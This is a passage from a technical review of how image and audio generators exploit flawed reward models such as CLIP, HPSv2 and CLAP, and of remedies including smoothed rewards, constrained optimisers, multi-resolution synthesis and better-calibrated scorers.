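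A rise in HPSv2 alone is even weaker evidence. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports an experiment in which the HPSv2 score kept rising while image quality collapsed at around update 160, with severe over-saturation. The training used a policy-gradient method, which never follows the reward's input gradient, so a noise-like gradient can't have been the direct cause. An over-saturated picture also stays over-saturated when its pixels change very slightly. If HPSv2 gives all these nearby pictures a high score, flattening the reward will hardly change the original picture's score.

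Kim and Sim asked 17 people to compare images made with and without RSA-FT, as a check that didn't rely on scorers. The images came from Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3, each trained separately with ReFL and DRTune. Participants preferred the RSA-FT images in all four cases, giving them 57% to 65% of the votes for visual quality and 57% to 68% for matching the text.

This study is the best evidence that RSA-FT improves images, though Kim and Sim acknowledge that it is too small for definite conclusions. It also didn't include AlignProp, where the scores improved most.

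### Local minimum or Gaussian average

RSA-FT is inspired by randomised smoothing, but Kim and Sim use a local minimum instead of an average over noise because it takes less compute. They suggest that averaging might be more robust but don't report testing it.

A local minimum suppresses isolated peaks more than averaging does, as the earlier one-dimensional example of a spike and a plateau shows. Averaging left a small remnant of the spike, but a local minimum with a radius of 0.1 removes it completely because there is always a lower point nearby. The plateau keeps its full height except within 0.1 of its edges.

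This difference is much larger for images, since random noise is almost perpendicular to any given direction. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ pixel values has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$, but typically moves the image only about $\sigma$ along the reward's gradient. At CLIP's common input size, $\sqrt d$ is 388. Taking the local minimum of the reward within CLIPAG's radius of 1.5 can move the image by 1.5 along the gradient. To move it as far, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 1.5 in pixel values that run from 0 to 1, which would obscure the picture.

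Milder noise would still make the image unlike those an ordinary encoder was trained on, so Kaur and colleagues used a network trained on noisy images. Averaging may therefore need a retrained scorer, though much less noise might be enough to smooth out very fine irregularities.

Averaging has one clear advantage, which is that the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, so random-looking parts that differ between noisy copies tend to cancel. RSA-FT's image perturbation uses the gradient at a single point, so nothing cancels. It can also miss a regular ripple in the reward. If the ripple repeats every $\rho$ exactly, the perturbation moves the image to the same place on the next ripple, where the gradient is unchanged.

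Averaging 20 copies, as Kaur and colleagues did, would take 20 passes through the reward model for each image, but the generator would still produce the image only once. Since the generator runs for dozens of steps, the extra computation may be acceptable.

### Adversarially trained reward models

The more obvious remedy is to train a preference model on adversarially altered images. Kim and Sim consider this impractical because robust models need more capacity and more labelled data. Their concern is reasonable when training from scratch, but FARE made CLIP's image encoder robust with little compute and no labels. Someone could fine-tune such an encoder on human preferences, or fine-tune HPSv2 itself with FARE's loss. The resulting drop in accuracy on unaltered images might make the reward worse, and only an experiment could show whether the better gradients would outweigh it.

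As of 2026, nobody seems to have published this experiment for images. Recent papers often use "adversarial" in a different sense. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) uses it as in generative adversarial networks, where one model learns to distinguish generated images from reference images while the generator learns to produce images that the first model mistakes for references. Because the reward model keeps learning, it can correct weaknesses that the generator has begun to exploit, unlike a frozen scorer such as CLIP-JEM.

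One version of this adversarial reward uses DINO, an image encoder trained on pictures without captions. The researchers conclude that DINO gives more reliable guidance than preference models. With PickScore as the reward, their method won 70% of comparisons on image quality, although they note that optimising for PickScore still tended to reduce quality. None of these experiments trained the reward model to withstand small changes to its input.

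Other researchers train directly against the visible failures. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* found that combining several rewards only partly reduced hacking. It then introduced ArtifactReward, a reward trained on a small, selected set of images to penalise artefacts. Adding ArtifactReward to existing rewards made the generators' images significantly more realistic. This approach targets the damage people see in images from fine-tuned generators, whereas adversarial training targets small alterations that such generators may rarely produce.

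Testing a robust reward model would require a comparison like the one in *HPSv3++* (2026), which trained the image generator Qwen-Image twice with the same settings and changed only the reward model. Twelve people compared the results for 100 prompts and preferred the images from the new reward 77.5% of the time. The same design would work for comparing ordinary and robust versions of one reward. However, *HPSv3++* used a policy-gradient method, so researchers would have to use reward backpropagation instead to test whether aligned gradients help.

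Some newer reward models are also no longer based on CLIP. *Arena-T2I Hard* describes HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2, as a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much larger model that takes both images and text. Such a model has its own image encoder, which couldn't simply be swapped for a robust CLIP encoder. Researchers would have to make the new encoder robust too, and the results for CLIP don't show how much that would reduce accuracy.

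## Limiting what the optimiser can change

A developer can also keep an ordinary encoder and restrict how the image may change. People who made pictures with CLIP were already doing this in 2021, two years before CLIPAG. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) suggests why this might be enough. Many images share nearly the same CLIP embedding. Some are recognisable pictures and others look like noise, and an unrestricted search through pixels usually ends at one that looks like noise. On this view, an ordinary encoder's gradient already contains information about the appearance of what the text describes, but an unrestricted search finds adversarial patterns first.

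All the restrictions filter the gradient, as a generator's weights do in reward backpropagation. If $J_R$ is the Jacobian of the pixels with respect to the numbers that the optimiser may change, such as the positions of some curves, a small gradient step moves the image along $J_RJ_R^\top g$ instead of the input gradient $g$. A restriction therefore changes the matrix $J_RJ_R^\top$, while robust training changes $g$. Restrictions don't change the score of any given image, so if the optimiser can still reach a fooling image, ordinary CLIP will score it above a good picture.

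### Averaging over crops and distortions

Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, found that the gradient from a single image was very noisy. Their program therefore makes many copies of the image, crops each one at random, and flips, stretches, tilts, recolours or adds noise to it. It then follows the gradient of the average score. For $n$ copies $T_i x$, where $T_i$ is a crop or a similar linear distortion and $g_i$ is the gradient at that copy, this is

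$$\nabla_x\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s(T_ix)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n T_i^\top g_i .$$

Suppose a fragile pattern raises the score with a slope of 1, but only in a single crop, because it depends on the exact position of each pixel. The outline of an ear raises the score with a slope of only 0.2, but does so in every crop. After averaging over $n$ crops, the fragile pattern has a slope of $1/n$ and the ear still has a slope of 0.2. The fragile pattern's slope is five times the ear's with one crop, but with 32 crops it falls to about 0.03, less than a sixth of the ear's.

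But each crop has its own fragile pattern. If the 32 patterns are perpendicular to one another, their average has length $\sqrt{32}/32\approx0.18$, close to the ear's 0.2, so averaging within a single step still leaves a gradient that is nearly half noise.

Most of the benefit comes from drawing new crops at every step. After 100 steps, the ear has grown to $100\times0.2=20$, while 3,200 fragile patterns have a combined length of only 1.8. With one new crop per step, the fragile patterns reach 10. Without any crops, the optimiser would follow the same fragile pattern at every step, and that pattern would reach 100. The example assumes that slopes stay constant and that fragile patterns never recur, but it fits Kaur and colleagues' finding that one noisy copy per step worked almost as well as 20.

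Averaging scores over crops can't remove a pattern that raises the score in most of them, such as the textures that Frans and colleagues got when they optimised pixels using distorted copies of the image. Cropping can also duplicate objects, because the encoder compares every crop with the full prompt. If the prompt asks for a sailboat, the highest-scoring picture may have one in each corner.

The choice of distortion seems to matter. In examples that Crowson and colleagues judged by eye, shifting and stretching the copies reduced clutter and unwanted duplicates, tilting them made the geometry more consistent, and adding noise separated the subject from its background.

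### Drawing with curves

A standard CLIPDraw drawing has 256 curves. Each curve has three to five control points, a thickness, and a colour with a transparency value, for a total of 11 to 15 adjustable numbers. The whole drawing has at most 3,840, compared with 150,528 for the pixels of the same image. The optimiser can't change one pixel independently of its neighbours, which rules out most noise-like patterns.

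Reducing the number of variables gives only limited protection. Restricting the optimiser to 3,840 random directions out of 150,528 would remove 97% of its directions but keep about $\sqrt{3840/150528}$, or 16%, of the gradient's length, so it could still find a fairly steep direction. Curves probably help more because each one is a large, visible shape than because they have fewer variables.

Even so, arrangements of curves can be adversarial. CLIPDraw produced nonsense without the distorted copies, and replacing CLIP with CLIPAG only partly made up for their absence. Curves are also well suited to forming letters, so this restriction doesn't stop CLIPDraw from spelling out the prompt.

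Using fewer curves restricts the optimiser more but also removes wanted detail. With 16 curves, CLIPDraw drew the Eiffel Tower as a few straight lines. With 32 and 64, the tower began to look three-dimensional, and drawings with more curves also had a coloured background and complex lighting. A comparable restriction for sound is to let the optimiser change only the settings of a synthesiser or an audio effect.

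### Searching a generator's latent space

VQGAN is an image generator that represents a picture as a grid of vectors, each rounded to the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Its decoder turns the grid into pixels. VQGAN-CLIP keeps the generator's weights fixed and uses CLIP's gradient to adjust the vectors, usually for 400 steps.

The decoder learned from real images, so it tends to draw plausible small details and can't easily produce arbitrary pixel noise. But the optimiser can still combine these details in ways that make no sense. Crowson and colleagues found that the unrestricted search gave unstructured pictures. Distorted copies made the pictures more coherent, but often left patches of unwanted texture. They therefore added a penalty on the size of the $N$ numbers $z_i$ in the grid:

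$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CLIP}}+\alpha\,\frac1N\sum_i z_i^2 .$$

The penalty pulls the vectors towards zero unless larger values raise CLIP's score enough to offset it. In the printed examples, it gives better structure and finer detail. But it penalises useful and adversarial vectors alike, and a strong exploit can outweigh it. A decoder can also produce fooling images, as Freiberger and colleagues showed with Stable Diffusion's.

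People rated how well the images matched 12 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. VQGAN-CLIP averaged 4.6, compared with 3.3 for a small public version of GLIDE with CLIP guidance and 2.7 for minDALL-E, an open imitation of DALL-E. Crowson and colleagues gave the other models an advantage by showing the best of five images from each. But they also chose the prompts, after long experience with these models. The study didn't include pixel optimisation or VQGAN-CLIP without its penalty, so it can't show how much the restrictions contributed.

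A generator with a narrower range gives more protection but can produce fewer kinds of image. Frans and colleagues searched the latent space of BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet photographs, and got images that were detailed but did not match unusual prompts.

### Optimising the starting noise

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, apply the same idea to text-to-image models that turn noise into a picture in a single step. The generator $G$ stays fixed, and the gradient passes back through it to the starting noise $\varepsilon$. For a prompt $c$, ReNO maximises

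$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,r_i\big(G(\varepsilon,c),c\big)+(d-1)\log\|\varepsilon\|-\tfrac12\|\varepsilon\|^2 ,$$

where the $r_i$ are four rewards (CLIP similarity, HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward), the $\lambda_i$ are their weights, and $d$ is the number of values in the noise. It takes 50 gradient steps and keeps the image with the highest reward, which takes 20 to 50 seconds on one GPU.

Optimising only the noise vector rules out more incoherent images than VQGAN's decoder does, because the complete generator produces the image. The optimiser can still exploit any flaw that the generator can produce. Noise optimisation also lacks the averaging over many images that protects fine-tuning, because it optimises each noise vector for a single image.

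The last two terms are meant to keep the noise typical of what the generator saw in training. Setting their derivative with respect to the length $\|\varepsilon\|$ to zero gives $\|\varepsilon\|=\sqrt{d-1}$, which is about the length of random Gaussian noise. But the terms don't constrain the noise's direction. A vector with a 1 in every position has length $\sqrt d$ and gets almost no penalty, although random sampling would almost never produce it.

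Besides using this penalty, Eyring and colleagues limit the number of optimisation steps, because the noise with the very highest reward might exploit the reward models. They also combine rewards so that the flaws of one matter less. The table shows how each reward affected SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion. The first three columns measure whether objects have the right colour, shape and texture, and the last is the LAION aesthetic score.

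| Reward | Colour | Shape | Texture | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.445 | 0.569 | 5.647 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.663 | 0.550 | 0.662 | 5.475 |
| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 0.545 | 0.686 | 5.752 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 0.507 | 0.624 | 5.711 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 0.610 | 0.733 | 5.611 |
| All four | 0.783 | 0.624 | 0.747 | 5.704 |

The CLIP row supports Fort and Whitaker's diagnosis. An ordinary CLIP model with no reported robust training improved all three measures of matching by about ten points, so its gradient must still contain useful information after passing through the generator. The evaluation used BLIP, so it is a reasonable check on CLIP but a poor one on ImageReward, which builds on BLIP.

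A smaller test with 50 prompts per category also shows that higher CLIP similarity does not always mean better images. Optimising CLIP alone raised the similarity from 0.362 to 0.483, while optimising all four rewards raised it only to 0.437. But the images optimised with all four rewards had the right colour, shape and texture more often.

The complete method did well on checks less closely related to its rewards. On GenEval, which uses an object detector, it raised SD-Turbo's average from 0.49 to 0.62. In a survey, people preferred its images to plain SD-Turbo's in 77% of comparisons.

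### Reward hacking through the noise

*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that limits on the noise don't prevent reward hacking. Its main example is Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), which adjusts the noise in a multi-step generator and penalises improbable values. With the LAION aesthetic score as the reward, DNO raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's average from 5.37 to 9.04 on animal prompts. But its image for a prompt about a fly contained no fly, and GPT-4o, as judge, preferred DNO's images to the original generator's only 42% of the time. When the reward was darkness, DNO produced almost completely black images.

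These results support the claim well, but the mathematical argument is weaker. Zhai and colleagues analyse a toy generator that repeatedly multiplies a number by $\theta>1$ and adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Starting from $z_1$ and $z_2$, the divergence between the two output distributions after $T$ steps is

$$\frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2-1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T}-1)}\,(z_1-z_2)^2 .$$

For large $T$, the factor in front is about $(\theta^2-1)/2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma=1$ and starting values 0.1 apart, the divergence is about 0.001 if $\theta=1.1$ and 0.5 if $\theta=10$, so no single limit on the noise is safe for every generator. But for any one generator, the divergence falls to zero as the starting values get closer. A simpler objection is that penalties like ReNO's don't keep the noise close to its starting value.

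MIRA therefore tries to penalise changes in the distribution of images instead. The exact divergence is too hard to compute, so the method minimises

$$-r(x_0,c)+\beta\sum_t\sigma_t^2\Big(\|s(x_t\mid z_0,c)\|^2-\|s(x_t\mid z,c)\|^2\Big),$$

where $z_0$ is the original noise, $z$ the optimised noise, and $s$ the diffusion model's estimate of the direction towards more typical images. The penalty compares only the lengths of these estimates, so two very different images can get the same value. It can also become negative, which a true divergence can't. Zhai and colleagues attribute the small negative values they saw to sampling error, but the formula allows them anyway. Why MIRA works is therefore less certain than that it holds the images back.

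MIRA kept its images closer to ordinary Stable Diffusion images than DNO did. The distance was 0.063 for MIRA and 0.281 for DNO on CMMD, a measure of the distance between two sets of images. MIRA's images also matched their prompts better, with an average CLIP score of 25.96 compared with 22.96 for DNO. In a survey, 100 volunteers preferred MIRA to DNO in 80.3% of comparisons.

MIRA avoids reward hacking partly by raising the reward very little. Its average aesthetic score was 5.65, only 0.28 above the original generator's. Choosing the best of 50 ordinary images gave 6.11 and took about a third of the time. GPT-4o still rated MIRA above this method in 62% of comparisons, but it had been instructed to mark down overly vibrant and sharpened images, which favours a method that changes little. In two other surveys, both with HPSv2 as the reward, MIRA won 55.75% of comparisons against DNO on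 a larger generator and 63.35% against ReNO, which apparently ran without its usual mix of four rewards in this test.

A robust encoder couldn't prevent most of the failures that Zhai and colleagues document. The aesthetic and darkness rewards don't depend on the prompt, and a black image is the darkest possible one. They didn't use CLIP similarity as a reward. Their results therefore show that a constrained search can still exaggerate or abandon the subject, but provide little evidence about whether it can produce meaningless texture.

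### Optimising at many resolutions

Direct Ascent Synthesis (DAS) needs no generator. It builds a 224 by 224 image from a stack of smaller and larger ones:

$$I=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\tanh\Big(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$

Each $P_r$ is an $r$ by $r$ pixel image, with $r$ running from 1 to 224. The hyperbolic tangent keeps the final pixel values between 0 and 1. The optimiser adjusts all the $P_r$ at once to raise the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the final image and the prompt.

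This helps because broad changes happen quickly, while fine-grained ones depend on the finest components. Suppose a coarse component adds one number to all 256 pixels in a 16 by 16 block. If every pixel has a slope of 0.01, that number has a slope of 2.56, and one gradient step changes the whole block 256 times as much as the finest component would. If half the slopes are 0.01 and half are −0.01, they add up to zero and the coarse component doesn't change.

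Unlike an optimiser limited to curves, DAS can produce any image, because its 224 by 224 component can represent every image by itself. If the stack includes every size up to that one, it has about 11.3 million numbers, 75 times as many as the image has pixel values. DAS only slows the optimiser's progress towards adversarial grain, so Fort and Whitaker's choice to stop after 100 steps probably matters.

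They also use 32 copies of the image at each step, shifted by up to 56 pixels and with added noise, and report that neither these distortions nor the multiple resolutions are enough alone. In their comparison, optimising pixels directly gives adversarial patterns. Adding the distortions and averaging over three CLIP models gives some structure, and adding the multiple resolutions as well gives a coherent picture. One model is enough, and using three improves quality only marginally.

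With the full method, ordinary CLIP produced recognisable volcanoes, winter streets and national flags. Fort and Whitaker also recovered the main objects and style of a photograph from its embedding, which has only 512 numbers. But CLIP still rewarded images that contained words, so they had to subtract a fraction of the similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to keep words out of the pictures. Another negative prompt, "multiple exposure", kept images from appearing on top of one another. They also found that some CLIP models worked particularly badly, for no obvious reason.

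The evaluation consists almost entirely of example images, with no human ratings, FID or held-out scorer. The only measurement is of how the images' power varies with spatial frequency. In natural photographs, power falls roughly as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the number of cycles across the image, and DAS images have the same pattern. Fort and Whitaker take this as evidence that the method leads to natural-looking solutions.

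The decomposition may produce this pattern by itself. A component of size $r$ speeds up the patterns it can draw by a factor of about $(224/r)^2$, and it can draw only those with $f$ up to about $r/2$. If the stack includes every size, the total for a pattern of frequency $f$ is

$$\sum_{r\ge 2f}\Big(\frac{224}{r}\Big)^2\approx\frac{224^2}{2f}$$

when $f$ is small. The size of the change is then proportional to $1/f$ and its power to $1/f^2$. A gradient of pure random noise would therefore already give the spectrum of a natural photograph after one step.

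### Whether an image prior can replace robust training

DAS is still good evidence that ordinary CLIP's gradient contains semantic information. A preference for broad shapes can't produce the cross on a Swiss flag, so the cross must have come from CLIP. This is compatible with Srinivas and colleagues' account, in which an ordinary gradient contains a useful part hidden by a much larger off-manifold part.

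DAS doesn't make robust training unnecessary, though, because restricting the optimiser fixes the image's movement without fixing the score. In the earlier worked example, the score had a slope of 0.1 along 100 natural directions and 0.01 along 150,428 unnatural ones. Suppose a restriction makes the image move a tenth as far along the unnatural directions. Then 87% of the squared movement is natural, the same share as when robust training cut the slopes themselves to a tenth. But with the restriction, the gain in score is proportional to

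$$100\times0.1\times0.1+150{,}428\times0.01\times0.001\approx1+1.5 ,$$

so 60% of it still comes from unnatural changes. With the robust encoder, the second term is 0.15 and the share is 13%. The image may look equally good in both cases, but only the robust encoder's score is a reasonable guide to how much it has improved.

The difference matters less to someone who only wants the picture. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026), a paper on how models represent images and text, uses DAS to generate images. It builds 448 by 448 images from components of 8 by 8 and larger because patterns from an unrestricted search exploit quirks of one model and transfer poorly to others.

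Robust training hasn't removed the need for an image prior either, since Ganz and Elad used distorted copies and a blurry starting image in CLIPAG's pixel-based generator. No published test seems to compare ordinary and robust CLIP, with and without multiple resolutions, while keeping everything else the same. Such a test would need held-out scorers and human ratings to show whether robust training and multiple resolutions fix the same problem.

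It is also unclear whether the multi-resolution idea would help train a generator. A developer could filter the reward's gradient in the same way before passing it back to the weights, which would favour broad changes over fine grain. But the smallest component in DAS sets the colour of the whole image, and the filter speeds up changes to that component most. The filter could therefore make over-saturation worse if the reward already favours vivid colours.

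## CLAP rewards and robust models of hearing

Programs that optimise sounds with CLAP usually restrict the optimiser too, either by adjusting only the settings of a synthesiser or an audio effect, or by using CLAP only to rank finished sounds. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what CLAP's input gradient would do to a raw waveform. The closest evidence comes from networks that recognise spoken words. When researchers used the gradients of ordinary versions of these networks to synthesise speech, listeners often couldn't recognise the words. Adversarially trained versions produced more recognisable speech.

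CLAP also has a problem that better gradients would not solve, which is that its scores agree only weakly with listeners' ratings.

### Equal changes that sound different

A digital recording is a list of samples, each giving the air pressure at one instant. Two seconds at 20,000 samples per second make 40,000 numbers. CLAP's encoder converts these samples into a spectrogram, which keeps the energy of the sound but discards the *phase*, the point each vibration has reached in its cycle.

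Changes in phase can be large and still inaudible. Flipping the sign of every sample changes a recording by twice its Euclidean norm, yet a listener hears practically no difference and the spectrogram stays the same. Inverting the pixel values of a photograph, by contrast, gives a negative. But some phase changes are audible. A click and a long hiss can contain the same frequencies in the same amounts and differ only in how the phases line up.

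Whether a small change is audible depends on the sounds around it, because of *masking*. A loud sound hides quieter ones that occur at about the same time and at similar frequencies. A faint hiss that is audible in a pause may disappear under a loud vowel.

For example, a two-second recording of speech might have 40,000 samples and an average amplitude of 0.1. If a change of Euclidean length 0.5 is spread evenly over the recording, its average amplitude is 0.0025, which is 40 times weaker than the speech, or 32 decibels (dB) below it. If the same change is confined to 10 milliseconds, its amplitude is 0.035, only 9 dB below the speech. It would be an obvious click in a pause, but it might go unnoticed during a loud consonant with similar frequencies.

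The encoder's first steps may also push the gradient towards quiet passages. CLAP's encoder takes the logarithm of the energy in each cell of the spectrogram. If a cell has amplitude $a$, its energy is proportional to $a^2$, and

$$\frac{d}{da}\log a^2=\frac{2}{a}.$$

Adding 0.001 to an amplitude of 0.1 raises the level by 0.09 dB, while adding it to an amplitude of 0.001 raises the level by 6 dB. A small addition therefore changes the encoder's input most where there was almost no sound, which is also where listeners are most likely to notice it. This is a prediction about CLAP rather than a measurement, since later layers of the encoder could counteract the effect.

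### Attacks on audio networks

Adversarial examples exist for sound as well. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, a neural network that transcribes speech, and made it output phrases chosen in advance. The best earlier attack could only produce phrases that sounded similar to the original.

Researchers disagree about how noticeable such attacks are. In *SirenAttack* (2019), people listened to 20 ordinary and 20 adversarial recordings of spoken commands, chose the word they heard from a list of ten, and separately reported any noise. The study concluded that the alterations had little effect on what people perceived. But *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) notes that successful audio attacks are often audible when the attacker limits them only by a simple distance measure. Both could be right, since someone can hear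 a hiss and still understand the word "stop". For a reward, a hiss that raises the score is adversarial even if everyone hears it, as is meaningless texture that raises the score of an image.

An attacker can also use masking to hide the alteration. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) does this with a psychoacoustic model, which estimates what people can hear. According to the paper, such models represent human hearing better than a simple distance does.

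CLAP's documented robustness problems mainly concern text. *Do Audio-Language Models Understand Linguistic Variations?* (2024) found that models like CLAP are not robust to paraphrased captions. Its remedy, RobustCLAP, trains on a small set of paraphrases and finds the right recordings more often for both original and reworded captions. *CORA* (2026) proposed a way to diagnose why searches still fail when users word the same request differently.

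Neither paper makes the audio encoder robust to altered sound. Published attacks on that encoder, and versions of CLAP trained to resist them, are hard to find, if they exist. The claims that CLAP's audio encoder is easy to fool and that maximising its score over raw samples would produce meaningless noise are therefore inferences from work on CLIP and speech recognition.

### Following the gradient into effect settings

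*Text2FX* (Chu, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2024) follows CLAP's gradient to adjust audio effects. The user supplies a recording and a description, such as "tinny" or "coming through an old telephone". The program starts with random settings for an equaliser (which boosts or cuts ranges of frequencies), artificial reverberation, or both. It then takes 600 gradient steps to bring the processed sound closer to the description. The optimiser can change at most 41 numbers, 18 for the equaliser and 23 for the reverberation.

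At each step, the program also shifts the recording in time randomly by up to 1.5 seconds. This resembles the random cropping in image programs, although Chu and colleagues use it to keep the optimiser from focusing on the recording's content instead of its sound quality.

They tried two objectives. The first maximises the ordinary cosine between the processed sound and the description. They worried that this might alter the content, for example by raising the volume, when the user wanted a warmer sound. The second objective therefore compares directions. With $f$ for CLAP's audio encoder, $h$ for its text encoder, $x$ for the original recording and $x'$ for the processed one, it maximises

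$$\cos\big(f(x')-f(x),\ h(\text{warm})-h(\text{not warm})\big).$$

In a listening study, people compared the processed recordings with the originals and rated on a scale from −2 to 2 whether each had changed in the requested direction. Chu and colleagues kept 924 evaluations from 167 people after excluding unreliable responses. The table gives the percentage of positive ratings. The last row is calculated from the first, as explained below.

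| Settings | Equaliser | Reverberation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.2 | 49.0 | 30.4 |
| Cosine objective | 48.3 | 51.6 | 47.2 |
| Directional objective | 45.5 | 53.2 | 50.6 |
| Better of the two objectives | 67.0 | 74.2 | 68.1 |
| Better of two random tries | 39.5 | 74.0 | 51.5 |

Chu and colleagues emphasise the success rate of 67% to 74%, but this counts a success whenever the listener liked either of CLAP's two versions. The program can't predict which version that will be. Random settings would also do better with two tries. If the tries succeed independently, at least one works with probability $1-(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the success rate of a single try. For reverberation, this gives 74.0% for random settings, practically the same as for CLAP's two versions.

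When single versions are compared, CLAP's gradient more than doubled the success rate with the equaliser but hardly helped with reverberation. One possible reason is that most of the reverberation prompts, such as "spacious", "cavernous" and "echoey", are requests for more reverberation, so almost any setting changes the sound in the right direction. Another is that CLAP may not represent reverberation well. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) points out that Text2FX assumes the embeddings contain enough acoustic detail, and cites another paper which argues that the embeddings fail to quantify noise or reverberation.

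When a result sounds wrong, the study doesn't show whether the gradient or the CLAP score is at fault. The optimiser may have missed the settings that CLAP scores highest, or it may have found them and they sound bad. With so few settings, researchers could tell the difference by also searching without gradients. The gradient would be at fault if this search found higher-scoring settings that listeners preferred, and the score would be at fault if listeners disliked the highest-scoring settings.

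The optimiser can also adjust a music generator's starting noise, as ReNO does for images. *DITTO-2* describes this approach, which it calls diffusion inference-time optimisation, or DITTO. *DITTO* (2024) shares its name, and *DITTO-2* (2024) writes the search as

$$x_T^*=\underset{x_T}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal L\big(F(x_0),y\big),$$

where $x_T$ is the starting noise, $x_0$ the finished music, $F$ a differentiable feature extractor and $y$ the target. If $F$ extracts the melody, for example, the search looks for noise that becomes music with a given melody. CLAP's audio encoder is also differentiable, so it can serve as $F$, with the prompt's embedding as the target. As in ReNO, the generator would then filter the scorer's gradient.

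### Searching synthesiser settings without the gradient

Cherep, Singh and Shand (2024), in *Creative Text-to-Audio Generation via Synthesizer Programming*, use CLAP to choose the 78 settings of a synthesiser. The synthesiser is differentiable, so their program, CTAG, could in principle follow the gradient, but they found the synthesiser's gradients highly unstable. This instability comes from how the sound responds to the settings, so it doesn't show that CLAP's own input gradient is bad.

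CTAG uses an evolutionary search instead. It proposes a batch of settings, synthesises a two-second sound from each, scores the sounds with CLAP, and uses the scores to propose the next batch. The experiments allowed up to 300 rounds.

Ten people listened to sounds generated from ten prompts, such as "Chainsaw" and "Train horn", and tried to pick the matching label from a list. They identified 56.0% of CTAG's sounds, compared with 59.5% for AudioGen and 34.0% for AudioLDM, two neural audio generators. They also rated CTAG's sounds as more like artistic interpretations than realistic recordings. Optimising CLAP's score can therefore produce recognisable sounds even without using its gradient, when a synthesiser limits the range of possible sounds.

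Automatic classifiers were much less successful than people at recognising these sounds. On ESC-50, which has 50 classes of everyday sounds, a classifier identified 16.4% of CTAG's sounds, compared with 23.0% for AudioLDM and 54.0% for AudioGen. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because people heard sounds made from different prompts. Cherep and colleagues attribute the classifier's low score to its training on realistic recordings. A low score from a held-out model doesn't necessarily mean that an optimiser has exploited flaws in the original scorer, since the held-out model may just be bad at recognising sketches.

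*AutoSynth* (2026), which compares several programs that turn text into synthesiser settings, gives a stronger reason for caution. On one of its two sets of descriptions, CTAG's sounds were the closest to the text according to CLAP, which had guided CTAG's search. But AutoSynth's sounds were closer on average according to LanguageBind, another model that matches text with sound. The paper concludes that CTAG's CLAP scores alone don't establish how well its sounds match the text. However, the comparison is between different systems, so it doesn't measure how much of CTAG's gain in CLAP score was spurious.

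Gradient-free search remains in use. *CTAG-FX* (2026) keeps CTAG's objective and evolutionary optimiser, then converts the chosen synthesiser settings into an effect for processing other sounds.

### Ranking music with CLAP

In *MR-FLOWDPO*, Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025) use CLAP even more indirectly. They generated 16 pieces of music for each of 20,000 text prompts and scored every piece with three models. CLAP measured how well the piece matched the text, the second model predicted its production quality, and the third estimated whether it was coherent. They then built 90,000 pairs in which one piece beat the other on all three measures, by an especially large margin on at least one, and trained the generator to favour the better piece in each pair.

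This preference training does not use CLAP's gradient. The average CLAP score fell slightly after training, from 0.29 to 0.28 for the smaller of two generators and from 0.29 to 0.27 for the larger, even though the winner in every training pair had the higher CLAP score. Listeners still preferred the trained generator's music, including for how well it matched the text. Ziv and colleagues also put target reward values in the prompt. Doing this without preference training lowered the smaller generator's CLAP score to 0.27, so the prompts may explain the fall.

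Ranking has its own risks. The coherence reward tended to score silence and noise highest, so Ziv and colleagues excluded pieces that scored above a maximum. Without that limit, training could have favoured silent or noisy music even though it followed no input gradient. They noticed the problem by examining high-scoring samples, and a more coherent gradient would not have revealed it.

### How well CLAP's score agrees with listeners

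Researchers also evaluate text-to-audio generators with CLAP's cosine similarity, called CLAPScore. In *Human-CLAP*, Takano, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) compared CLAPScore with listeners' ratings of 2,405 pairs of sound and text, which included real recordings and generated sounds. The rank correlation with the ratings was 0.280 for a widely used version of CLAP from LAION and 0.278 for Microsoft's, where 1 means that the score and the listeners put the pairs in the same order and a value around 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

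They then fine-tuned LAION's model on 1,925 rated pairs, which raised the correlation to 0.457. For generated sounds alone, it rose from 0.338 to 0.583. CLAP's embeddings can evidently support a much better score than ordinary training produces.

CLAPScore agreed least with listeners on sounds from Tango 2, with a correlation of 0.144. Ziv and colleagues describe Tango 2 as a generator fine-tuned with a text-audio alignment score as its only reward. Selecting sounds by a score tends to remove the differences that the score can detect, which would weaken the correlation. But the correlation was almost as low for the original Tango, at 0.178, and the fine-tuned scorer also did worst on Tango 2, so the sounds may just be harder to rank.

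In *AQAScore*, Kuan, Chang and Lee (2026) tested an alternative to cosine similarity. They asked an audio-language model whether a recording contains the sounds described in the text, and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the score. The table compares this score with five versions of CLAP. The first two rows are rank correlations with listeners' ratings, and the rest are percentages.

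| Test | CLAPScore | AQAScore with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings in the RELATE dataset | 0.35–0.43 | 0.56 |
| Ratings in the PAM dataset | 0.38–0.48 | 0.59 |
| Choosing the better of two sounds, RELATE | 70–76 | 78 |
| Choosing the better of two sounds, prompts with three events | 57–62 | 68 |
| Choosing the caption with the right order of events | 15–22 | 67 |

The RELATE correlations are higher than those Takano and colleagues report for the same dataset. This could be partly because the two papers use different versions of CLAP and filter listeners differently, and because *Human-CLAP* replaces negative cosines with zero.

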